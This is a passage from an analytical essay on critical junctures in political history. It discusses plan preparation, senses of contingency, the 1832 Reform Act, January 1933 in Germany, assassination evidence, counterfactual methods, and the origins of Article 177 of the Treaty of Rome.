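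A plan that exists before the opening is an antecedent condition that widens the range of options people can choose from. Usually, someone near the decision has to know about the plan, and it has to be detailed enough to carry out before the opening closes. Germany's phase-out law of 2002 met both requirements in 2011. Officials can also draft a proposal during a crisis, but a complicated reform may take longer to design than the opening lasts.

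A plan can also affect the choice itself. A minister under pressure may prefer a proposal with a draft bill and a cost estimate over a rival that exists only as a slogan. Years of work on a plan may also have won it supporters in the civil service or in other parties. In these cases the plan is a productive condition in Soifer's sense, because it influences which option is chosen during the opening, even though it dates from before it. Rival plans, party interests and the strength of the opposition usually affect the same decision.

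Third, drafters can include rules that give people a reason to defend a plan after it is adopted. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome had this effect, though the governments did not intend it. How long an institution lasts is a matter of path dependence, and a plan that is easy to adopt may still be easy to repeal.

The weak claim about preparation requires only the first of these effects, while the strong claim requires the second to be so powerful that little else affects the choice.

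### An invented example

A small calculation shows how far apart the two claims are. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a group wants a government to create a new agency and thinks this could happen only in a crisis. The chance that the government adopts its plan within ten years is then

chance of adoption = chance of an opening × chance that the plan is available in the opening × chance that it is then chosen.

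Let the chance of an opening be 0.3. The group has only a rough idea of the agency, so the chance that a workable plan is available in time is 0.2. If one is, the chance that the government chooses it over rival plans or doing nothing is 0.25. The chance of adoption is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

Now the group drafts a full bill, estimates the costs and briefs officials, which raises the chance of availability to 0.9. If nothing else changes, the chance of adoption becomes 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.0675, or 6.75%. Preparation has made adoption four and a half times as likely, which may well justify the work, although the plan will still fail more than nine times out of ten.

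| Invented case | Opening | Available | Chosen | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough idea only | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.5% |
| Full plan ready | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 6.75% |
| Full plan ready, with twice the chance of being chosen | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.5% |
| Full plan ready, and a ready plan always wins | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 27% |

The last row shows the strong preparation claim in its purest form. Its figure is four times as high as the one in the second row, where preparation affects only availability. Adoption is still far from certain, because an opening may never come.

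The table also suggests that more drafting helps most when little has been drafted, and that the group would then do better to look for allies. Once the chance of availability is 0.9, perfecting the plan can raise the chance of adoption only to 7.5%, while winning over the people who will choose could raise it to 27%.

Low results like these are typical of any outcome that needs several things to go right. Dunning gives a similar calculation, based on the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's argument about how long a country stays on a path. If a country has a 0.8 chance of staying on the path at each of three independent steps, its chance of staying on it through all three is only about 0.5. At 0.7 per step, the chance is about 0.3.

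The steps in the invented example need not be independent, but the chance of each must be calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A structuralist would add that all three may depend on the same earlier conditions. The German anti-nuclear movement helped to create the party that negotiated the phase-out law, and it probably made Merkel more likely to return to that law after the accident. Preparation can therefore raise more than one of these chances. It can also provoke opponents into preparing a rival plan, which would lower the chance that the original plan is chosen.

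The calculation also helps to explain why Friedman's claim looks so convincing in hindsight. It assumes that every adopted plan was ready when the opening came. But in the second row, the government still rejects a ready plan at three out of four openings.

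## How leaders choose when constraints are loose

Capoccia calls the outcomes of openings contingent. Scholars use that word in more than one sense, and what someone with a plan should do depends on which sense applies.

### Two senses of contingency

Capoccia and Kelemen, following Isaiah Berlin, call an outcome contingent if the people involved could plausibly have decided differently and a different decision would have changed the institution. The European Court's 1963 ruling meets only the first condition, since the Court might well have reached the same position later.

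Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, uses "contingent" differently, to describe an event whose explanation "appears to fall outside of existing scientific theory." Someone who knew the earlier conditions, and everything social scientists have learned about such situations, would still not have expected it. A political scientist would count an earthquake as contingent in this sense, although nobody chose it.

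Suppose a minister seriously considers two bills and picks the one that every theory of party politics predicts. Her decision is contingent in Berlin's sense if she could have picked the other bill and the result would then have differed. It is not contingent in Mahoney's sense, because theory predicted it. Mahoney's sense also depends on what researchers know, so a decision made in 1832 may stop being contingent if someone publishes a better theory of party politics next year. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* lists Berlin's idea under free will and agency and Mahoney's under path dependency.

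Understanding Society's *Contingency and explanation* (2017) describes a problem with explaining contingent events. An explanation shows that the circumstances made an event necessary or likely, which seems to leave little room for a different outcome. The same blog's *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) finds a similar tension in the idea of path dependence. The problem is serious for Mahoney's sense of contingency, because an event with a good theoretical explanation no longer counts as contingent. It is milder for Berlin's, because a historian can explain why Merkel suspended the reactor extension and still think she had a real alternative, just as people can give reasons for taking a job without claiming that they had to take it.

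The difference affects what a planner can do. In the invented example about a new agency, the government chose a ready plan with a probability of 0.25. That figure could describe something like a lottery, in which accidents that nobody can foresee or influence decide which plan wins. The group could then only keep its plan up to date and wait. But the figure could also reflect the group's ignorance about a decision that a few identifiable people will make for their own reasons. The group can then find out who they are, what they want and which objections worry them, and it may be able to raise the probability. Contingency in Berlin's sense gives a planner some chance to influence the result, although how much depends on how the decision is made.

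### Building a coalition: the Reform Act of 1832

In early nineteenth-century Britain, a single landowner could control a seat in Parliament for a village with a few dozen voters, while Manchester and Birmingham had no members of their own. Reformers had been trying to change this for decades. In 1785 the prime minister, William Pitt, proposed abolishing 36 of the smallest constituencies, and the House of Commons refused. Charles Grey moved for a broader reform in 1797 and lost by 256 votes to 91.

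Ertman relates the eventual reform to two old conflicts, one over the rights of religious minorities and the other over "Old Corruption", the critics' name for a patronage system that rewarded well-connected people at public expense. In the 1820s, politicians became willing to vote with different allies. Wellington and Peel, the two politicians whose choices Ertman stresses most, both opposed parliamentary reform.

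In 1829 Wellington, the prime minister, and Peel, his home secretary, carried a law allowing Catholics to sit in Parliament. Both had long opposed this, but they feared unrest in Ireland. Many of their Tory supporters felt betrayed. A few of these Ultra-Tories came to support parliamentary reform because they thought a Parliament more answerable to Protestant voters would have rejected the law. In November 1830 Wellington declared that he would resist any reform of Parliament. Within two weeks enough Ultra-Tories had voted with the opposition to defeat his government, and the king asked Grey to form a new one.

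Grey's first bill survived in the Commons by a single vote in March 1831. An election then gave him a larger majority, but the House of Lords blocked reform, and Grey resigned in May 1832. Wellington tried to form a government that would pass a milder bill, but Peel refused to join and the attempt failed. Grey returned to office and got the act through.

Popular pressure probably made reform more urgent in 1830. Farm labourers rioted across southern England that year, and the July revolution in France frightened the propertied classes. But pressure had also been high in 1819, and the government answered it with repressive laws, so pressure does not explain why a majority for reform existed in 1830 and not eleven years earlier. The split among the Tories seems to have been necessary for that majority, and it followed from decisions that Wellington and Peel could have made differently.

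The case fits the strong preparation claim poorly. Detailed proposals had been available since the 1780s and had failed. The bill that passed was a new one, which a committee of four drafted for Grey in the winter of 1830–31, after Wellington had fallen from power. Decades of agitation had made reform a familiar option and committed Grey to it, which fits the weak claim. But the opening lasted long enough for the detailed plan to be written after it began.

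### A few people under pressure: Germany in January 1933

Turner's study of January 1933 concerns a decision that a few men influenced but only President Paul von Hindenburg could make, whereas the reform of Parliament took years and needed hundreds of votes. No German government had held a dependable majority in parliament since 1930, so chancellors relied on the president's emergency decrees and needed his confidence more than parliament's.

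General Kurt von Schleicher became chancellor in December 1932, after helping to push out Franz von Papen. On 4 January Papen met Hitler in secret at a banker's house in Cologne, and over the following weeks he worked out terms for a joint government. Schleicher meanwhile asked President Hindenburg to dissolve parliament and postpone the next election beyond the constitutional limit, which would have let him govern with the army's backing. Hindenburg refused, and Schleicher resigned on 28 January. Papen assured Hindenburg that conservatives would outnumber the Nazis in the new cabinet and keep Hitler under control. Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January.

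Capoccia and Kelemen report three of Turner's reasons for thinking a military regime was still possible. The army had the power to keep order and push the Nazis to the margins, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. Its share had fallen from 37 per cent in July 1932 to 33 per cent in November.

There is also evidence against him. In late 1932 the army ran a planning exercise and concluded that it might not be able to contain Nazi and Communist unrest at the same time. Schleicher had used this result against Papen, so it may have been too pessimistic, but it makes the success of a military regime less certain. Berlin's two conditions are useful here. It seems very likely that Hindenburg could have decided otherwise, since he had Schleicher's request in front of him. It is more speculative that a military regime would have kept Hitler out for good, though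 even a year's delay might have mattered while his party was losing support.

The merits of the competing proposals seem to have counted for little in this case. Schleicher and Papen each had a scheme ready, and Schleicher held the higher office. But Hindenburg liked Papen and had come to distrust Schleicher. On Turner's account, no plan for a return to full democracy, however good, would have had a chance that month.

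### A result nobody wanted: confessional parties

In both these cases someone got roughly what he wanted, at least at first, but in the case Kalyvas studied nobody did. Confessional parties, which organise voters around their religion, became major forces in countries such as Belgium, Germany and Italy. Kalyvas found, as Capoccia reports, that the Catholic Church and conservative politicians had both weighed the costs and benefits of such parties and opposed them, so the Church did not create them to defend itself, nor did the politicians create them to win votes. The bishops did not want party politicians to become rival leaders of the faithful, and conservatives did not want to depend on the Church.

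The parties grew out of how both groups responded to liberal governments that attacked the Church's influence in the late nineteenth century. In Belgium, for example, a Liberal government passed a law in 1879 to secularise primary schools. The bishops told Catholics to boycott the new schools, and parishes opened their own, which required committees, money and volunteers. Conservative politicians who wanted to defeat the Liberals now had a network of supporters, which helped them win the election of 1884. Catholics went on to govern Belgium alone for thirty years. Each step was a reasonable response to the one before it. But once Catholic activists had organised and won, they had interests of their own, and neither the bishops nor the old conservatives could easily disband them.

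France had no such party in this period, although Kalyvas thinks the structural conditions were right. Most of the population was Catholic, and republican governments attacked the Church's role in education at least as fiercely as the Belgian Liberals had. Lipset and Rokkan's conflict between Church and state was therefore present, but it did not produce the party one would expect from their account. Kalyvas concludes that such conditions had at best an indirect effect and that the choices of the Church and the conservatives were decisive. Consistent with this view, Albert de Mun, a Catholic deputy, set out to found a Catholic party in 1885 and gave up when Pope Leo XIII made his disapproval known. A large Christian democratic party appeared in France only in 1944, and it faded in the 1960s.

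A structuralist could answer that France was already different. Many French conservatives still hoped to restore the monarchy, so they had less reason to build a Catholic party inside a republic they wanted to abolish. This weakens France as evidence for free choice, but it does not affect Kalyvas's finding about the countries where Catholic parties did form.

This kind of contingency is harder for a planner to use than the kind in Germany. Persuading the bishops or the conservatives would have achieved little, since both already opposed the result. The activists who mattered most in the end were barely organised when the conflict began.

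### Were the leaders free to choose?

The obvious objection to all three accounts is that leaders are products of structure. A society's institutions determine who can rise to high office. A leader's class, party and career shape what he wants, and powerful groups can punish him if he defies them. If so, a historian who explains an outcome by a leader's decision has described only the last in a series of causes.

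Capoccia and Kelemen treat it as an empirical question whether organised interests dictated what Germany's leaders did in January 1933. They accept that if so, there was very little "critical" about that month, because whoever held office would have done the same. Leaders and their aides leave letters, diaries, minutes and draft orders, from which a historian can often learn which options they discussed, who put pressure on them and whether they gave way. Capoccia and Kelemen add that there may be as much evidence about the options leaders considered and dropped as about the one they took. Turner worked largely from documents that earlier historians had not been able to use, and he looked specifically for vested interests directing events from behind the scenes. He concluded that the men involved were "free to make political decisions according to their own predilections."

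That answers only part of the objection. Documents can show whether someone forced Hindenburg to choose as he did, but attributing the choice to his "predilections" doesn't explain where they came from. He was an elderly field marshal with little sympathy for democracy, and nearly everyone with access to him was a conservative. A structuralist can argue that Germany's institutions had given the decision to men who were bound to choose some kind of authoritarian government.

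This is probably right, but it does not fully explain the result. Papen and Schleicher were both former army officers from the same conservative circles, and Schleicher had arranged for Papen to become chancellor. Yet in January 1933 Papen worked to put Hitler in office, while Schleicher wanted to rule without him. Their shared background explains why neither tried to restore democracy, but not the disagreement that mattered, which was about Hitler.

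### Evidence from assassination attempts

Even the best documents cannot show what a different person would have done in the same office. To test whether individual leaders matter, a researcher would ideally remove some at random and leave others in office. In *Hit or Miss?*, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2009) found a close approximation to this experiment in the history of assassination.

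Jones and Olken compared successful assassination attempts on leaders with failed ones. Comparing countries whose leaders were killed with those whose leaders were not would be misleading, because assassins are more active in troubled times, and trouble can change institutions by itself. Whether a bullet kills a leader or misses him is largely a matter of luck. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall about thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded beside the place where he had been speaking. If success is close to random among attempts, countries where the leader died should otherwise resemble those where he survived, and later differences are probably due to whether he died.

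Bunk's *Stop Pretending You Know How This Will End* describes a dataset of 298 assassination attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. The analysis of political institutions uses 221 observations and accounts for the type of weapon, since some weapons are deadlier than others, and for the number of attempts in the same country and year.

When the target was an autocrat, a move to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after a successful assassination attempt than after a failed one. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the data are compatible with an effect between about 2 and 24 points. The share of leadership changes made by regular means over the following twenty years was also about 19 points higher after a successful attempt. For democratic leaders, the estimates were small and very imprecise. For autocrats and democrats together,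 the average effect on democratisation was about 8 points, which is not clearly distinguishable from zero.

Delatte and Sherstnev (2022) reran the analysis in *Reproduction with DoubleML of 'Hit or Miss?'*, an unpublished exercise at the University of Southern California, and got exactly the same figures with the original method. They then tried several machine-learning methods that make fewer assumptions about how the weapon and the number of attempts affect the outcome. The estimated effect of killing an autocrat stayed between roughly 11 and 16 points. The estimates for democracies varied much more, from about 1 point above zero to 12 points below it. Because they used the same data and the same assumption that an attempt's success is a matter of luck, their work supports the calculations but does not independently test the finding.

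The comparison is also ambiguous. As *Do Assassinations Change History?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains, a gap between successful and failed attempts could arise because the successes helped democracy, the failures harmed it, or both. Jones and Olken tried to separate these effects by matching attempts with similar situations in which no attempt took place. This evidence is weaker, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the successes, and that failed attempts slightly reduce the chance of democratisation, perhaps because surviving autocrats crack down on their opponents. Olken later said, in the article that Bunk reposted, that they saw no such crackdown in democracies.

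The study is good evidence against the view that individuals never matter, since it is hard to see how deep social forces could determine whether a bullet hits. But it also partly supports structuralists, because the effect of a leader's death seems to have depended on the kind of regime he led, which is an antecedent condition. The study also measures what happens when a leader dies, not what leaders do with an opening. An autocrat's death may only loosen the constraints, in Soifer's terms, and leave others to decide what comes next. The luck involved is also much closer to Mahoney's sense of contingency than to Berlin's, so the best statistical evidence that individuals matter concerns the kind of contingency that planners can do least about.

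### Holding a plan but not the decision

Most people who prepare plans for a crisis will not be the ones who decide what to do when it comes. The history of the Reform Act suggests that they should watch for quarrels among defenders of the existing rules. Reformers did not create the split over Catholic emancipation, and the Ultra-Tories who brought Wellington down mostly did not share the reformers' aims. A plan that only its natural supporters can accept may fail in an opening like this one, because the extra votes come from people who want change for other reasons. Since Grey's committee could draft a bill in a few weeks, knowing which versions these new allies would tolerate may be more useful than having a finished text.

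In a situation like that of January 1933, access to the decision-maker matters more than broad support. The planner needs to know who will advise that person and to have earned the advisers' trust beforehand, since a month is too little time to earn it from scratch. This advice is uncomfortable because it favours insiders, and access to the president doesn't make a plan good.

Leaders may also have to decide what kind of crisis they are in before they look for a remedy. Mark Blyth, whose work Capoccia discusses, argues that powerful groups compete to define an economic crisis, and that whoever wins largely determines which new institutions seem to solve it. In the 1970s, organised business in the United States and Sweden promoted the view that inflation was the main problem, and persuaded other groups to see their own interests in the same way. Ronald Krebs similarly argues that when leaders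 present a small war as a mission to transform another society, the result usually falls short of the promise and pressure for reform at home follows. He says this usually does not happen when they present the war as restoring an earlier state of affairs.

If Blyth is right, a detailed plan can suddenly become irrelevant when leaders settle on a different account of what went wrong. A planner can prepare by working out which accounts are likely and whether the plan would suit more than one. It is hard to know how much persuasion contributed in Blyth's own cases, because business in the 1970s also had donors, foundations and sympathetic newspapers. With those advantages, it might have won with a different argument.

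Even a planner who wins the decision may not get the intended result. Papen had a plan, the right connections and a president who accepted his advice, and the cabinet that took office on 30 January 1933 was close to the one he had negotiated. He expected to control Hitler from inside it, but by the end of summer 1934 the Nazis had murdered Schleicher and two of Papen's aides, and Papen was no longer in the government.

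## How to tell whether a moment was critical

Papen could have refused to deal with Hitler. The claim that Germany would then have escaped the Nazi regime is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have followed from something that did not happen, and nobody can observe the alternative. Many historians used to dismiss such claims as "virtual history". Capoccia and Kelemen think students of critical junctures need them, because a choice is critical only if a different choice would have led somewhere else. They describe how to keep such speculation close to the evidence.

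### From the institution to the road not taken

A researcher first names the institution and the outcome to be explained. Japan's policy of relying on nuclear power, for example, was a different institution from its system for regulating reactor safety. After Fukushima, parliament created a new safety regulator, but the nuclear power policy survived, though most reactors have not restarted. The researcher then identifies the people whose decisions could settle the outcome. For the phase-out proposed in 2012, they were Prime Minister Noda and a few ministers, along with the business associations that could make the decision damaging for them.

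The researcher then lists the options these people discussed and judges how close each came to adoption. The Japanese phase-out came fairly close, since the ruling party endorsed it before Noda postponed it.

The last step, tracing what each option would probably have led to, can change the verdict. If Noda had pushed the phase-out through in September 2012, the Liberal Democrats would probably still have won the election that December and could then have reversed the phase-out, as the German parliament did with its own in 2010. Noda had a real choice, but it may have made little difference to Japan's nuclear policy today.

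To judge whether a moment was critical, Capoccia and Kelemen recommend a detailed narrative that covers both the decisions people took and the ones they considered and rejected. Some researchers use game theory instead. They write down each person's possible moves and what that person stood to gain from each. This forces them to say what would have followed from moves nobody made. But a model simple enough to solve may leave out too much of a complicated crisis, and it may not fit another country. A narrative can include more of the record, though the detail may obscure the important decisions.

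### Changing as little history as possible

A counterfactual is more believable when it changes less history. Capoccia and Kelemen take this "minimal-rewrite rule" from Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who edited a book on counterfactuals in world politics. One way to follow it is to consider only options that the people involved had, seriously discussed and narrowly rejected.

A historian can ask, for example, what would have happened if Peel had agreed to join the government Wellington tried to form in May 1832, because this changes one man's answer to an offer he received. It is much riskier to ask what Britain would have been like if Parliament had accepted Pitt's reform proposal in 1785, because this changes nearly fifty years of politics before the Reform Act.

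The rule also excludes counterfactuals in which the supposed cause and its effect are so far apart that other things could not plausibly have stayed the same. This is a problem for the whole approach. A juncture is critical because its effects last, but the longer they last, the less anyone can say about the alternative. Capoccia and Kelemen claim only that there may be enough evidence for informed speculation "at least on the immediate consequences" of a different decision. A historian can say with some confidence what a cabinet under Wellington and Peel would have done in its first months, but can hardly say what the British electorate would have looked like in 1900.

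Mahoney also requires the alternative to be the option that theory predicted people would adopt. This fits his own definition of a contingent event as one that theory did not predict. But it would exclude an option that leaders nearly chose for reasons no theory covers, so it seems too strict as a general rule.

Researchers can check whether a moment was critical by looking at other countries, where the alternative outcome may have happened. Kalyvas, for example, could compare France, where Catholic politicians did not build a lasting party, with Belgium, where they did. Such comparisons are less useful when the cases happen at different times, because leaders in the later case may have learned from the earlier one.

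### Why near misses have to be included

In February 1932 armed supporters of the far-right Lapua Movement gathered at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki, and demanded that the Finnish government resign. President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, who owed his election partly to the movement, told its followers over the radio to go home. Most of them did, and Finland remained a democracy.

A researcher who looks only for changes of regime will find nothing in Finland that year. Capoccia's own study of interwar Europe includes both democracies that collapsed and democracies that survived such crises, Finland among them, so he can ask what leaders in the surviving democracies did differently. If he had studied only the collapses, any feature they shared, such as a deep economic slump or a large extremist party, could have looked like a sufficient cause, even if the survivors had it too.

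To find near misses, a researcher has to select cases by whether a crisis occurred, not by how it ended, for instance by taking every democracy in which an extremist movement seriously threatened the government. Deciding which threats were serious still takes judgement, because it is easy to assume later that a failed threat never had a chance. A threat counts as serious if people at the time had good reason to think it might succeed.

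### A score for comparing junctures

Historians often disagree about which of two moments mattered more for the same outcome. Capoccia and Kelemen propose a score for this purpose, which combines how much a juncture raised the probability of the outcome with how long its effect lasted:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) ÷ (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ ÷ T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the length of its legacy. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as its input grows and is negative for inputs between 0 and 1.

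Suppose that decisions taken within one month raised the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6, and that the result lasted twelve years, as Hitler's regime did. These probabilities are illustrative, not estimates for Germany. Dividing the rise of 0.5 by 1 − ln 0.6, which is about 1.51, gives about 0.33. Twelve years is 144 times as long as one month, and ln 144 is about 4.97, so the score is 0.33 × 4.97, or about 1.6.

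A decision that raised the probability only from 0.9 to 0.95, in a juncture half as long as its legacy, scores about 0.03 (0.05 ÷ 1.05 × 0.69). The first set of decisions scores about fifty times as high, even if this one came just before the outcome and looked more dramatic.

| Illustrative case | P₀ | P₁ | T₁ ÷ T₀ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early decisions with a large effect | 0.1 | 0.6 | 144 | 1.6 |
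| Late decision with a small effect | 0.9 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Near miss: a regime almost falls within a month, then survives ten years | 0.3 | 0.9 | 120 | 2.6 |

P₀ is the lowest probability *during* the juncture so that the score counts near misses. If a regime's chance of survival falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in a crisis and people's decisions bring it back to 0.9, comparing only the first and last figures would give a score of zero.

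The divisor favours junctures that leave the outcome nearly certain. A rise from 0.4 to 0.9 counts for more than one from 0.1 to 0.6, although both are rises of 0.5. Taking the logarithm of the time ratio keeps very old events from always scoring highest. It also gives a negative score to any juncture that raised the outcome's probability but lasted longer than its legacy, which rules it out as a critical juncture.

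Capoccia and Kelemen call the score a "heuristic device", an aid to thought, and don't expect anyone to calculate it for real cases. They write that assigning precise probabilities in historical explanations is obviously problematic. The formula is also one of several ways to combine the same quantities, so a score of 1.6 has no meaning by itself. The score can help two historians find out whether they disagree about the probability beforehand, the probability afterwards or the length of the effect.

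They define that length in two ways. Next to the formula, T₁ is the time between the end of the juncture and the outcome, but elsewhere, including in their German example, it is how long the effect lasted. The second definition fits their argument better, but under it nobody can give a final score to a recent juncture whose legacy has not ended.

The formula also does not distinguish people's choices from other causes. An earthquake that raised the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6 would score as high as a cabinet decision that did the same. A researcher therefore has to use the narrative to show that people's choices caused the rise.

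### Article 177 and the rulings of 1963 and 1964

Capoccia and Kelemen apply these ideas to the European Union to ask which moment did most to turn its founding treaties into something like a constitution. Scholars widely credit the European Court of Justice with this change, although Boerger and Rasmussen, in *Transforming European Law*, note growing criticism of this view. One candidate is the adoption of Article 177, which lets national courts refer questions to the Court. The other is the pair of rulings on individual rights (*Van Gend en Loos*, February 1963) and on the precedence of European over national law (*Costa v ENEL*, July 1964).

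They argue that only Article 177 was a critical juncture. They point out that the Court had a standing motive to make such rulings, that national courts and governments accepted the two doctrines gradually, and that the doctrines did not apply throughout the Community until 1979. A juncture that ran from 1963 to 1979 would have lasted sixteen years.

This makes a large difference to the score. The negotiations on the Treaty of Rome took about seven months. If the legacy runs to 2007, when Capoccia and Kelemen published their article, the time term is about 4.5 for Article 177 and only 0.6 for the rulings. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Capoccia and Kelemen date Article 177 from the decision to include it and the doctrines from the time everyone had accepted them, although national courts also needed years to get used to Article 177. If the juncture for the rulings is the seventeen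 months between them, their time term rises to 3.4, and the case against calling them critical depends almost entirely on whether the Court would have reached the same position later anyway.

That is less certain than Capoccia and Kelemen suggest. Karl Roemer, the Advocate General who gave the Court an independent opinion, advised against the central finding in *Van Gend en Loos*. Two of the seven judges had joined the Court only the year before. Rasmussen (2023), in *Between Constraints and Innovation*, argues from archival research that both rulings departed from the system the governments had negotiated, which was meant to leave national constitutional orders intact. This evidence doesn't prove that other judges would have refused permanently, since a court can have a lasting interest in expanding its power against the wishes of governments. But it does make a different decision in 1963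 a small and plausible change to history.

### Who proposed Article 177?

Capoccia and Kelemen call the inclusion of Article 177 highly contingent. As evidence, they cite a story from Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and Anne-Marie Slaughter that a minor German customs official suggested the article, but archival records suggest it was someone else.

A committee of legal experts drafted the treaty's provisions on the Court. According to Rasmussen, the German delegates asked for a complete rethinking of the Court's powers, and the committee debated this at several meetings in December 1956. On 13 December the Italian delegate, Nicola Catalano, proposed that national courts should refer questions of European law to the European Court. Catalano, a government lawyer who favoured a federal Europe, had just spent three years in the legal service of the High Authority, the executive of the European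 Coal and Steel Community, and had represented it before that community's court.

Catalano also had models to work from. Article 41 of the 1951 treaty that created the Coal and Steel Community already let its court rule on whether the community's acts were valid when the question came up in a national case. Rasmussen finds that Catalano's main inspiration was Italy's 1953 law on its new Constitutional Court, which lets an ordinary judge who doubts that a law is constitutional send the question to that court.

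None of the committee members Rasmussen names was a customs official. The committee kept no minutes, so some official may have raised the idea earlier. The German request for a rethink may be part of why the official in the story is German. But the evidence for Catalano is much better than the evidence for the customs official, and an experienced lawyer adapting two existing procedures is a very different origin from a chance remark by someone with no particular interest in courts.

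### What the correction changes

An idea that a minor official had by chance could easily never have come up. But if the idea came from a lawyer who was answering a request to rethink the Court's powers, and who had a precedent in the earlier treaty, somebody else might well have proposed something similar. Some kind of reference procedure was therefore probably more likely from the start than Capoccia and Kelemen assumed, which raises P₀ in the score. If P₀ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, and the other figures stay the same, the score falls by two-fifths.

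But the correction does not show that Article 177 was inevitable. Most of the committee thought the Commission and the governments would protect firms and individuals well enough by taking states that broke the rules to court, and the committee could have relied on those cases alone for enforcement. The governments had also rejected a constitutional design for the new community, which gave them a reason to refuse anything that looked like one.

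The form of the procedure was also undecided. Catalano wanted the European Court to rule on whether member states were applying European law correctly, which would have let private litigants challenge national laws through their own courts. But he wanted only courts of last instance to be able to refer questions. The final article let the Court interpret European law but not judge how a state had applied it. It allowed any national court to refer questions and required courts of last instance to do so.

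The alternatives closest to what happened are a treaty with no reference procedure and a treaty with a narrower one. Without any procedure, neither *Van Gend en Loos* nor *Costa v ENEL* could have reached the Court as it did, since both were references from national courts. If only courts of last instance could refer questions, both cases might still have reached it, because the Dutch customs tribunal in the first had the final say on such matters and the sum at stake in the second was too small for an appeal. But the Court would not have received the later flow of questions from lower courts, which Capoccia and Kelemen consider essential to its growing influence.

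In 1971 the member states gave the Court power to interpret a separate convention, signed in Brussels in 1968, under a more restrictive procedure than Article 177 (Fritz 2015, *The First Member State Rebellion*). This shows that governments could choose a narrower version. But by then they had seen what the Court did with Article 177, so their caution is weak evidence about what they would have done in 1957, though it does support the view that they had not foreseen the article's effect.

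Boerger-de Smedt (2012) argues in *Negotiating the Foundations of European Law, 1950–57* that most governments deliberately chose not to give the communities a constitutional basis, but that a small number of politicians and jurists managed to put the potential for one into the treaties. The customs official had made Article 177 look like an accident, but in the archives it looks more like a choice by a few identifiable people, which is contingency in Berlin's sense.

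The corrected story also gives preparation a larger role. Catalano could submit a draft two days after the committee first discussed enforcement because he knew procedures that already worked. His colleagues then changed the draft significantly. We would expect this from the weak preparation claim, since his preparation gave the committee an option but did not determine the version it adopted.

### Critical event analysis

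Capoccia and Kelemen's score measures a juncture's whole effect as a single change in probability. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney separate two questions that this score combines: whether the outcome could have happened without the event, and whether the event was enough to bring it about. They define a critical event as a contingent event that is causally important for an outcome in a particular case.

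One way to measure an event's contingency and causal importance is to imagine many possible versions of history. If the event happens in 80% of them, its probability is 80% and its contingency is 20%. It is necessary to the extent that the outcome fails to happen without it, and sufficient to the extent that the outcome follows whenever it happens. To count as causally important, an event must score well above 50% on at least one of these last two measures and well above zero on both. The second requirement excludes trivial conditions, such as the existence of lawyers, which Europe needed to have a common court but which did almost nothing to produce one.

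Nobody can count possible histories, so García-Montoya and Mahoney suggest looking for the exception closest to what actually happened. To test whether an event was necessary for an outcome, a researcher looks for the smallest change to history that removes the event but leaves the outcome. To test whether it was sufficient, the researcher keeps the event and looks for the smallest change in the surrounding circumstances that prevents the outcome. The larger the change required, the more necessary or sufficient the event was.

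Article 177 does better on the test of necessity than on the test of sufficiency. Without it, the Court would have had to build its doctrines from cases that the Commission or governments brought. The drafting committee had kept that route weak by including no penalties and giving the Court no power to annul a national law. Turning that route into a constitution-like system would probably have taken several other changes, so Article 177 looks close to necessary. It looks less sufficient, because the judges could have followed Roemer's advice in 1963. Capoccia and Kelemen would answer that another case would soon have given the Court another chance. But Article 177 only needs to be somewhat sufficient to pass, and it probably is.

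The rulings are harder to classify. Capoccia and Kelemen accept that the two doctrines were necessary, but think that the Court's interests made them likely. On that view, the rulings were important but not contingent, so they were not critical events. If Rasmussen is right that the judges broke with the treaty's design, the rulings were less predictable and may have been critical. The answer also depends on how the researcher defines the event, because the Court was much more likely to adopt these doctrines at some point than to adopt them in 1963 and 1964.

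García-Montoya and Mahoney do not expect most outcomes to have a critical event behind them. They recommend testing a rival, gradual explanation, in which many small and unremarkable causes may all push the same way. That explanation has some force here, because national courts sent the European Court more and more questions over the years, and each answer gave the Court another precedent to cite. But somebody first had to create the procedure for sending those questions.

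### Where the probabilities come from

All these methods depend on someone estimating probabilities after learning the result. Knowing the result makes it seem more likely than it was. Turner, who studied January 1933, warned that purely impersonal explanations lend "a spurious air of high probability to what happened". A historian who wants to show that a decision mattered can make the opposite mistake and exaggerate how open the situation was.

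The score depends heavily on the estimates. In the one-month, twelve-year example, a historian who puts the final probability at 0.4 instead of 0.6 gets a score of 0.8, while one who puts it at 0.8 gets 2.8. Both could cite the same documents, and the more than threefold difference comes entirely from a judgement that neither can prove. Critical event analysis has the same weakness, because the researcher decides which possible histories are close to the real one.

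Evidence from before the result was known can limit the influence of hindsight on judgments about whether a moment was critical. In early January 1957, about three weeks after Catalano submitted his draft, a note circulating in the French government concluded that the new court had little in common with the coal and steel court and would be closer to the International Court of Justice in The Hague. Its writers evidently did not expect the treaty to become anything like a constitution. But they may have been poor forecasters, since Rasmussen thinks the French government neither understood the legal questions well nor took much interest in them. Catalano, who had worked with the earlier court and knew what he was proposing, might have thought it much more likely that the treaty would become like a constitution.

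## Why the choice becomes hard to reverse

The procedure Catalano proposed in December 1956 is still in force, as Article 267 of the present EU treaty. Researchers usually explain such survival by path dependence. But passing a law is not always enough to start that process. Germany's phase-out law of 2002 lasted eight years before parliament overturned it.

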